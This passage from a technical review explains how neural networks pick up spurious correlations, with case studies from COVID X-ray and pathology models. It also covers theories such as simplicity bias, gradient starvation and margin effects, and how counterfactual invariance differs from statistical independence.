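They then swapped the left–right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, which multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, but the markers differed systematically between the sources.

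External tests can miss some shortcuts too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in the new hospitals as well as the old ones. If such a property correlates with COVID-19 in both sets of hospitals, a classifier can use it without its score dropping.

### Current foundation models

Those studies trained their own networks on fairly narrow data, whereas foundation models are large networks trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. Grisi and colleagues found that pathology foundation models strongly encode the medical centre, and other studies link this to specific mistakes.

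de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on TCGA images of five cancer types from five centres. From the vectors of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. The study also classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, and examined the neighbours that had voted for a wrong answer. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, a fifth of these neighbours should come from the image's own centre if the centre makes no difference. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

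*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on tissue from 34 centres and found robustness deficits in all of them. Models trained on larger and more diverse data did better, as did vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it had learned to associate the hospital with healthy tissue.

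Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, varied p_D(z | y) directly. They froze six pathology models and trained classifiers on slides from two centres. They raised the correlation between centre and diagnosis in steps while keeping the number of slides fixed. They measured this correlation with Cramér's V, which is 0 for independent variables and 1 when each determines the other. Colour and label in the coloured digits have a V of 0.8. Centre and diagnosis were always uncorrelated in the test slides, so a fall in accuracy indicated that the classifier relied on the centre.

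Accuracy fell as the training correlation rose, across models and datasets. With one common method of combining image patches into a slide-level prediction, balanced accuracy averaged over all levels of correlation ranged from 67% for KAIKO to 85% for CONCH, a vision-language model. This average reflects both reliance on the centre and general ability. KEEP, the other vision-language model, averaged 86% on one breast cancer task but 55% on another, barely above chance.

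The same problem occurs with other equipment and other organs. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) used 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients and found that eight foundation models captured differences between scanners, which biased the classifiers built on those models. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that differences between data sources could outweigh the clinical signal in models of brain scans.

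A correlation in the training data does not always cause much measurable harm. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (*Counterfactual Marginalisation*, 2026) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs after removing up to 95% of the men with the condition and of the women without it. On a test set balanced by sex and disease, the average loss hardly changed, from 0.444 to 0.443. When they averaged each prediction over artificial versions of the X-ray with the patient's sex and age altered, the loss rose from 0.501 to 0.614. They interpret this increase as bias that the ordinary test missed. But heavy reliance on sex should also have raised the loss on the balanced set, so part of the increase may come from the artificial images.

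In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on top of DINOv3, a current general-purpose vision model, to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs. Editing the railway tracks could change the classifier's prediction. It was still 96.4% accurate on average across the combinations of train type and tracks, and retraining it to ignore the tracks raised this to 97.2%.

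### When a correlated feature is legitimate evidence

One can object that none of these models made a mistake in using the nuisance. Colour predicts the label in natural data, where a predictor that uses it is wrong 10% of the time instead of 25%, and no other predictor does better. A faint shadow on an X-ray is also more likely to be pneumonia in a hospital where a third of the X-rays show the disease than in one where a hundredth do, and a doctor would be right to take this into account. Puli and colleagues themselves say that the best model for any single source uses the relation between nuisance and label.

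The objection is correct that using the correlation between nuisance and label is optimal if the correlation will hold in deployment. Calling its use an error requires another assumption, which could be about deployment or about what the representation is for.

The premise about deployment is that the relation between nuisance and label may change. How likely a change must be to favour ignoring the nuisance depends on what could replace the present relation. Suppose the relation between colour and label in the coloured digits will be either the same in deployment or reversed. Following colour then gives higher expected accuracy than following shape only if 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) > 0.75, where π is the probability that the relation stays the same. This requires π > 81.25%. If the alternative is random colour, the threshold is 62.5%. π cannot be estimated from a single source of data, so someone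 has to judge it from knowledge of how the correlation arose.

A stable correlation can still defeat the purpose of a model. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube might score well in every hospital, yet miss the untreated emergency patients who most need the diagnosis. Using a correlation can also count evidence twice. A doctor who already knows the pneumonia rate on the ward should not treat a score that reflects the same rate as new evidence from the lungs. People who plan to reuse a representation for tasks they have not yet chosen cannot assume that today's correlations will hold in those tasks.

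A model should not always discard the nuisance. Puli and colleagues note that information about the nuisance can help a model extract information about the label from the rest of the input. For example, the Mount Sinai emergency department's scans had inverted colours, with air in white. A network has to detect the inversion to read the lungs correctly, even if pneumonia is equally common in every department, so that department and label are uncorrelated.

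### Uninformative features and unchanging predictions

People who call a correlation spurious may mean either that a feature should not predict the label or that predictions should not change when the feature does. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that neither requirement implies the other. He was responding to Matt Gardner and colleagues, who had argued in 2021 that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can reverse what a word contributes.

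Eisenstein's example is a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was great". Each review has a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The label is the sentiment, which depends on the verb and the adjective but not on the dish.

Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar generates praise of pizza and criticism of sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and criticism of pizza and praise of sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. A pizza review is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. If α = 0.8, this is 90%, so the dish predicts sentiment as accurately as colour predicts the label in the digits. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review does not change its sentiment, so it should not change the prediction either.

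The reverse case arises, for example, when four kinds of review are equally common. "Was great" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" are negative. Half of the reviews containing "great" are positive, and so are half of those containing "wasn't". Neither word predicts the sentiment on its own, but replacing either one in a review reverses the sentiment, so predictions should change with both.

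Such an exact balance is rare. In most collections of reviews, "great" will appear more often in praise than in criticism, and nobody would want a model to ignore it. If pizza and sushi are each mentioned equally often in positive and negative reviews, dish and sentiment are no longer correlated, but "delicious" is still a sign of praise. The two correlations look the same in a count of words and labels. Only someone who knows how sentiment depends on the words, or has a causal model of that dependence, can tell which one a model should ignore. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations can't be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge.

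Negation remains a difficult case. Interest in spurious correlations in language grew partly because negation words strongly predicted the answer "contradiction" in a task that should require comparing two sentences. In Eisenstein's grammar, however, neither requirement justifies treating "wasn't" differently from "great". He suggests that the distinction might be justified by considering many tasks together and preferring features that each inform only a few labels.

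## Which of several predictive features a model learns

A person who understands a task may know which correlation a model should ignore, but ordinary training uses only inputs and labels. Suppose the label of a coloured digit is its shape s, with no random flips, and its colour z matches the shape in every training image. The predictors f₁(x) = s and f₂(x) = z then give the same answer on every training image, so they have equal loss for any loss function and any number of images. They also perform equally well on held-out images from the same source. Only something outside the data, such as the network's architecture, its initial weights or the optimiser, can favour one over the other.

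*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by learning chess or by following the arrows, but only learning chess will help it in a game without arrows.

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, prove a version of this argument for models that predict a sound from a video. Here the signal s is the event that makes the sound and the nuisance z is its appearance. Suppose each event has its own appearance in training, so that z = π(s) for a one-to-one function π, and let μ(s) be the average sound of event s. (The full version also includes the scene, which sets the loudness.) The predictors μ(s) and μ(π⁻¹(z)) then have the same training error, and no predictor has a lower one. If the test data make appearance independent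 of the event, the squared error of the second predictor is higher by

E‖μ(s′) − μ(s)‖²,

where s′ is an event drawn at random, independently of s. The second predictor does as badly as one that plays the sound of a random event.

A perfect correlation in only part of the dataset can still affect what a network learns. Xu and colleagues tied appearance to the event for half of the event types and randomised it for the rest. On decorrelated test data, the network's error was 0.0488 for the tied events and 0.0012 for the others. The same ambiguity arises for probes that classify statements as true or false if truth coincides with some other property throughout their training data.

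### What the exceptions contribute

If colour matches shape in 99% of 1,000 images, either feature gives the right label for 990 of them, and classifying by colour instead of shape fails on only ten. The standard Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 show water birds on land and 184 show land birds on water. Those 240 are the only images in which using the bird instead of the background improves the prediction.

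In the noisy coloured digits, the best predictor had to use colour because shape did not fully determine the label. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so the best predictor can ignore the background, yet ordinary training produces networks that rely on it. One reason is that a network can fit the exceptions without learning the feature that determines the label. For example, a network that uses colour to classify the 990 images can memorise peculiarities of the other ten and reach 100% training accuracy with little use of shape. The proposed explanations differ on why training would produce this solution rather than one that relies on shape.

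### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the positive examples all lie above zero and the negative examples all lie below it, and four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands.

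One study trained networks on artificial data with one linear feature and many five-band features, each of which determined the label on its own. To see which features a network used, the study shuffled the values of some features among the examples and left the rest alone. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once left it unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the banded features, so those features were not too hard to learn.

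The same happened with images that had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph had essentially no effect on their outputs. One of these architectures, trained on the photographs alone, reached 95.4% accuracy.

The preference can also lower accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. In another experiment, the linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several seven-band features predicted all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised many of the examples whose labels the linear feature could not predict.

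Shah and colleagues also proved that, on a simplified version of these data, gradient descent trains a network with one hidden layer to use the linear feature and leaves its weights on a three-band feature close to zero. Experiments like theirs depend on datasets whose features someone has defined in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) addressed this limitation in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* by defining the bias rigorously, and showed that networks with one hidden layer have it.

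How easy a feature is to learn depends on the data as well as the network. Xu and colleagues kept the correlation perfect and varied how strongly the event showed in the video. A network's error on decorrelated data was 263 times its error on data like the training set when the event signal was weakest, and 2.7 times when it was strongest. In a more realistic test, the sound depended on the direction in which a handwritten digit moved, and the digit's colour matched the direction throughout training but was random in the test clips. Networks identified the direction in every test clip when the movement was large, but in 21% of clips when it was small and the frames were noisy, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

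Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Logic*, found a comparable preference in arithmetic. They trained 600 very small transformers, in 12 configurations, to add and subtract numbers up to 100. None of the trained models learned an exact solution, although hand-set weights could produce one. Many instead learned a roughly linear relation between the size of the numbers and the answer, and failed on numbers in the thousands. Normalisation, rescaling and a graded curriculum did not fix this. The paper calls the bias structurally inevitable in such transformers, a strong conclusion to draw from models with six-dimensional internal vectors and 2,000 training steps.

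Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early in training, but doesn't explain why they fail to learn a more predictive feature later. They argue that it also can't explain why a network relies more on one linear feature than another.

### Gradient starvation

A possible answer to the first point is that learning one feature removes the incentive to learn another. Let y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the prediction. The margin m = y·f(x) is then positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope is

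1/(1 + eᵐ).

This factor scales an example's contribution to every weight update. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If colour alone has given an image a margin of 5, the image contributes about 75 times less to learning anything else, including shape, than it did at a margin of 0. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

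Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

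Their theorem covers two coupled features in a very wide network, whose output they approximate as a linear function of its weights. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. As a remedy, they propose *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2)·f(x)². This discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature.

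On the noisy coloured digits, the penalty raised accuracy in the reversed test environment from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned colour, since it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4% on images with the digit removed. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. This is weak evidence for starvation, because colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time in the two training environments combined and shape 75%, so an ordinary network can be expected to follow colour even without starvation. The penalised network scored only 70% on its training data. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test environment, as is usual for this dataset, and describe the result only as a probe of how much control the method gives.

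CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a better test because hair colour is visible and determines the label. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

### Large margins

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent can keep lowering it by increasing the margins even after every prediction is right. Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a linear predictor is trained this way on linearly separable data, its weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

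One might expect this solution to ignore an unreliable nuisance. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that it does in the simplest case, where the input contains only a fully predictive signal and a two-valued nuisance. Adding one more detail to such an input can change the result. Take these photographs, with a cow labelled 1 and a penguin −1:

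| Photograph | Animal, x₁ | Background, x₂ | Unique detail, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (many) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Penguin on snow (many) | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Cow on snow (one) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The background takes larger values than the animal, as a stand-in for a feature that is easier to pick up. The unique detail might be a fence post that appears in only one photograph. For a linear predictor f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, a margin of at least 1 on every photograph requires

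w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 2w₂ + 4w₃ ≥ 1.

Without the fence post, w₃ drops out and adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution uses the animal alone, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. With the fence post, the shortest solution is w₁ = w₂ = w₃ = 1/3. Its squared length is 1/3, compared with 1 for the animal alone, and it also classifies every training photograph correctly. But although the animal is a perfect and linear feature, a model with these weights classifies a new cow on snow, with no fence post, as a penguin, because the score is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. It also classifies a new penguin on grass as a cow.

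The outcome depends on the size of the nuisance and the number of exceptions. If the background took the values 1 and −1, the weights would be 5/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and the predictor would get new exceptions right. It would also get them right if the original data had four exceptions, each with its own unique detail, because memorising four photographs adds more to the norm of the weights than memorising one.

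Puli and colleagues prove a general form of this result, with random noise in place of the fence post. In their experiment, the signal determined the label, the nuisance agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large as the signal, and the other 298 input dimensions were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on data where the nuisance agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy on such data was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of parameters cannot explain the failure.

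Nagarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without separate noise dimensions. They observed that the shortest weight vector that can classify a set of handwritten digits gets longer as the set grows. Fitting a few exceptions by their shape therefore takes a much shorter weight vector than fitting all the digits that way, so the max-margin solution uses the nuisance for the majority. They call this a *geometric skew*, and it grows as exceptions become rarer.

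They also found an effect of stopping training after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same influence. If the nuisance agrees with the label 90% of the time and is the same size as the signal, the first step adds 0.8 to its weight for every 1 added to the signal's. Later steps can correct this, but by then the gradients are small. The nuisance's relative contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it can require increasing training from a thousand steps to a million. To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers took a balanced dataset and copied the examples in which nuisance and label agreed until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. The copies do not change the max-margin solution, but the networks relied more on the nuisance.

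If large margins are the problem, a loss that discourages them should help. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses, including spectral decoupling, without telling the networks which images were exceptions. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 69% to between 75% and 79%. On CelebA, worst-combination accuracy rose from 58% to between 70% and 77%. These figures are averages of two runs. They support the margin explanation, but gradient starvation also predicts that spectral decoupling will work. Puli and colleagues argue for the margin explanation because spectral decoupling works in their linear experiment even though an assumption behind part of the starvation analysis fails there.

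Their proof that equal margins lead to the signal holds only when there are more examples than input dimensions. In the example of the cows and penguins, both solutions give every photograph a margin of exactly 1, so a preference for equal margins would not determine which one the model learns.

### Correlation strength and training length

Xu and colleagues measured how the strength of the correlation interacts with the length of training. Their artificial data had eight events and eight appearances, and each input was a vector of 32 numbers in which the event showed less strongly than the appearance. The appearance matched the event with probability ρ and was random otherwise. The table gives the network's mean squared error in predicting the sound when appearance was independent of the event:

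| Length of training | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Random noise in the sounds accounts for 0.0009 of the error, so at correlations up to 0.95 the longest training removed nearly all of the shortcut. At 0.99 the shortcut lasted much longer but also largely disappeared. At 1.00 longer training strengthened it, as one would expect when no example counts against relying on appearance. The error on data with the training correlation did not reveal the shortcut. In a related experiment with 3,000 steps, this error was between 0.0010 and 0.0012 at every correlation from 0.5 to 1.

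Longer training therefore helped at a correlation of 0.90 in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but not in Puli and colleagues' linear experiment at the same correlation. This is probably because the linear model saw the same 1,000 examples repeatedly and could memorise the hundred or so exceptions. Xu and colleagues appear to have generated new examples for every batch of 256. If so, 6,000 steps at a correlation of 0.99 would include about 13,000 exceptions, and using the event would be much easier than memorising a unique detail of each. Longer training may not have the same effect on a fixed dataset.

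### What the representation holds and what the readout uses

A model whose predictions follow a nuisance variable may still represent the signal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary images and on birds cut out and placed on plain grey. When bird type and background had a 95% correlation in the training set, accuracy was 74% for the worst combination of bird and background in the ordinary images, and 94% for the worse-recognised type of bird on grey. When the training set had no exceptions to the correlation, the first figure fell to 38% but the second was still 94%. These networks could recognise the birds, but a conflicting background had more influence on their predictions.

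To change the weighting, the researchers froze r(x) and replaced the readout with a new linear one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of every combination of label and nuisance. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and the nuisance is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to determine whether an online comment is toxic, and the nuisance is a mention of a demographic group.

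| Dataset | Worst combination, before | Worst combination, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall when the readout relies less on the nuisance because they weight each combination by its share of the training data. The worst combination improved about as much as it did with a leading method that trains the entire network using nuisance labels.

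The Waterbirds networks may have learned about birds during pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many birds. A second experiment trained networks from scratch on images similar to Shah and colleagues' stacked digits and photographs. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed the signal, which was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half and got 0% right in the worst combination. A linear readout trained on balanced data could still recover the bottom digit or the clothing from r(x) with high accuracy, but it could not reliably tell cars from trucks. When the halves disagreed in 1% of training images, the readout recovered all three kinds of signal nearly as well as a network trained on the signal alone.

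These results are compatible with the identification argument, which concerns the labels a predictor gives and does not determine what else r(x) contains. The balanced data provide evidence that the original training set lacked. The results also show that Shah and colleagues' finding applies to a network's output, which can be insensitive to a feature that the network's representation still contains.

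Retraining the readout can only reweight what r(x) already holds, as the cars and trucks show. Kirichenko and colleagues also used it to make an ImageNet network classify objects more by shape and less by texture. When the two conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% for a network trained from scratch on images without the usual textures. The method also needs a balanced dataset, so someone has to know the nuisance and label it. Retraining leaves the nuisance in r(x), where the new readout can still use it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst combination but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

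### Scale and pretraining

When predictive features are perfectly correlated in the training data, the labels provide no evidence about which one to learn, however large the network is. Xu and colleagues made their network 400 times larger, going from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters, and its error on decorrelated data went from 0.173 to 0.184. Even the largest of these networks is tiny by current standards, but the argument does not depend on size.

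Pretraining can make a signal available without making a network trained on top use it. The same study took a frozen image network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small network on top of it to turn handwritten digits into musical tones. In training, each digit always had its own colour. When the colours were random, only 16% of the predicted tones matched the digit, against 10% by chance. A second network, trained on the same frozen representation with a penalty for changing its output when the colour changed, got 93% right, which shows that the representation did contain the digit.

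Carretero and colleagues' pathology classifiers relied on which medical centre the data came from, despite pretraining. In Kömen and colleagues' comparison, models trained on larger and more diverse data were more robust, but they also differed in architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

A specific shortcut is also hard to detect in a large model whose training correlations nobody controlled. Xu and colleagues altered 24 real videos and gave them to MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates sound for video. Removing the colour changed the type of sound in 62% of cases, and random noise that distorted the pictures by the same amount changed it in 60%. The model may therefore be sensitive to any disturbance of that size, rather than relying on appearance in particular.

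## Counterfactual invariance and statistical independence

When training labels do not determine whether a model should follow the signal or the nuisance, a developer can add a separate requirement that favors the signal. The most direct is counterfactual invariance, where changing only the nuisance leaves the prediction unchanged. But a dataset usually shows each cow on only one background, so it lacks the inputs needed to test this. Statistical independence between prediction and nuisance is easier to check because it requires only ordinary data with the nuisance recorded. Invariance implies some form of independence, with the form depending on how the data arose, but independence does not imply invariance.

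### The definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance in terms of potential outcomes, a concept from causal inference. Each item in the data has one potential version for every value the nuisance could take. For a photograph of a cow in a meadow, x(grass) is the photograph itself. x(snow) is the photograph that would have resulted if the same cow had stood on snow, with everything the background does not influence left as it was. Only one of these versions is in the dataset. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to z if

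f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except possibly on a set of items with probability zero.

This definition covers backgrounds, scanners and topics, because it does not require the changes to form a group. But it does require an account of what the nuisance influences. If a reviewer had liked a pair of shoes more, they might have written a longer review with warmer adjectives, and x(z′) would then include the extra length. Replacing "bad" with "great" in the finished review therefore only approximates x(z′).

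### Two causal structures

Two datasets of texts and labels can look alike even though the text causes the label in one and the label causes the text in the other. In an example of the first kind, shoppers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and their votes y depend on what the review contains. A developer may want to predict helpfulness regardless of sentiment z, meaning whether the reviewer liked the product.

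In the other case, called anti-causal, the label causes the text, so the model predicts a cause from its effect. For example, a viewer gives a film a star rating y and writes a review to explain it. The film's genre z also influences the text, but replacing a comedy actor's name with a romantic lead's should not change the predicted rating.

Listing everything in a text that might matter would be hopeless, so Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts by their causal relation to y and z. These are possible examples of each part:

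| Part of the text | Text causes label (helpfulness; nuisance is sentiment) | Label causes text (rating; nuisance is genre) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by z | Clarity of the writing | General praise, such as "superb" |
| Affected by z, with no causal link to y | Warm or cold adjectives | Names of comedy actors |
| Affected by z and causally linked to y | Length, if enthusiasts write more and readers value detail | "Hilarious", if reviewers use it only for good comedies |

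A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the unaffected part.

A common cause or selection may also link the label and the nuisance, as in the chest X-ray datasets. For example, books may attract both upbeat reviewers and readers who readily vote reviews helpful, so positive sentiment correlates with helpfulness.

### The independence each structure implies

An invariant predictor uses only the part of the input that the nuisance doesn't affect, so it can be correlated with the nuisance only if that part is too. Veitch and colleagues use this to prove three results. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of", and "| y" means "among inputs with the same label".

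| Causal direction | Source of the association between y and z | Every invariant f satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label | Common cause, no selection | f(x) ⊥ z |
| Text causes label | Selection, no common cause, and a purely spurious association | f(x) ⊥ z \| y |
| Label causes text | Common cause, selection or both | f(x) ⊥ z \| y |

In the first row, clarity and the type of product both affect the votes, but neither affects the other. Sentiment depends on the type of product, so it is also independent of clarity. A predictor based on clarity therefore satisfies f(x) ⊥ z.

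Comparing only reviews with the same label can create a correlation between sentiment and a feature that is otherwise independent of it. Suppose half of all reviews are clear and, independently, half are about books. All book reviews are upbeat, and the rest are downbeat. The label y is whether readers find a review helpful, which they do exactly when it is clear or about a book. Every helpful downbeat review must then be clear, but only half of the helpful upbeat ones are. The output f(x) of a perfect clarity detector therefore violates f(x) ⊥ z | y, where z is sentiment, even though the detector doesn't use sentiment.

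In the third row, the rating determines how much general praise a review contains. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, "superb" will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies. This difference disappears among films with the same rating, so the relevant independence is conditional on y.

The second row needs more assumptions. Clarity affects the label, and the label affects which reviews enter the dataset, so selection can make clarity correlated with sentiment. Holding the label fixed removes this correlation, but only if nothing else links sentiment to the label. A common cause would create a new correlation, as in the books example, and so would an effect of sentiment on the votes through length. The association must therefore be purely spurious, which means that given the unaffected part and z, the rest of the text adds no information about y.

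A dataset with several nuisance variables may need several independence conditions. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) shows that the correct condition for an attribute depends on whether its association with the label comes from a common cause or from selection.

### The cost of the wrong condition

Imposing the wrong independence condition can rule out a good predictor, as the coloured digits without random label flips show. Shape determines the label, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the two labels are equally common. A predictor that follows shape is always right, and changing an image's colour never changes its prediction. This predictor satisfies f(x) ⊥ z | y because its prediction is constant for each label, but it violates f(x) ⊥ z because it outputs 1 for 90% of red images and 10% of green ones.

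Suppose the developer nevertheless requires f(x) ⊥ z. The predictor must then output 1 for the same share q of red and green images. Since 90% of red images have label 1, it must be wrong on at least |0.9 − q| of them. Since 10% of green images have label 1, it must be wrong on at least |q − 0.1| of those. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8, and the colours are equally common, so any predictor independent of colour has an average error of at least 40%.

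*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a predictor is independent of group membership, its error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

Reaching 60% accuracy also requires using colour. One predictor that does so outputs 1 for digits 5 to 9 and 0 for digits 0 to 4 on red images. On green images it outputs 1 for all digits from 5 to 9 and for eight ninths of the digits from 0 to 4, chosen by some irrelevant detail of the handwriting. It satisfies the condition because it outputs 1 for 90% of images of each colour, and it is correct on all the red images and 20% of the green ones. Changing an image's colour would change its prediction 44% of the time. A predictor that ignores colour can satisfy the condition only if its output is also independent of shape, which limits its accuracy to 50%.

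If z is a protected attribute such as race, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, f(x) ⊥ z is called demographic parity, and f(x) ⊥ z | y is called equalized odds. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show which of these two conditions is equivalent to counterfactual fairness in a given causal setting. For example, demographic parity is the equivalent condition if race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits it. These equivalences assume that causal effects do not cancel exactly. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes the broader claim in its title, which Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, refutes with a counterexample. The counterexample standardises a measurement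 within each of two groups, so that the scores have the same distribution in both. Whether a person would have had the same score in the other group depends on how that person's two potential measurements are related. This relationship cannot be observed in any dataset, because each person belongs to only one group.

### Independence without invariance

The same problem affects predictors in general. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an extreme example. Let z be 0 or 1, let u be a fair coin toss independent of z, and let

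f = z XOR u,

which is 1 if z and u differ and 0 if they are equal. In the coloured digits, u could be whether the pen stroke is thick or thin, if half the digits of each colour and label have thick strokes. The prediction is 1 for half of the red images and half of the green ones, so f is independent of colour. It is also independent of colour given the label. But f(x(0)) = u and f(x(1)) = 1 − u, so changing the colour changes the prediction for every image.

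To show how little independence establishes, Fawkes and Evans sort the possible responses to a two-valued nuisance into four types. The output may always be 0, always be 1, equal z, or be the opposite of z. Suppose a predictor outputs 0 for a share p of inputs at either value of z, and let λ be the share of inputs for which it always outputs 0. The shares of the four types are then

λ, 1 − 2p + λ, p − λ and p − λ.

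The last two types change when z changes, so the flip rate is 2(p − λ). The data determine p but not λ. If p is one half, λ can be anything from 0 to one half, which puts the flip rate anywhere from 100% to 0. The maximum flip rate is lower when the predictions are unevenly split. If the output is 0 for only 10% of inputs, at most 20% can flip. This limit comes from the frequencies of the predictions, and independence does not lower it further.

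Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions, conditional or not, implies any bound on the flip rate. Researchers often assume faithfulness, which means that any independence in the data comes from the causal structure and not from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption rules out examples like XOR, which depend on the unlikely coincidence that the coin is exactly fair. But exact invariance is also a coincidence in this sense. Fawkes and Evans show that among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, those with an invariant outcome have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over them would almost never be invariant.

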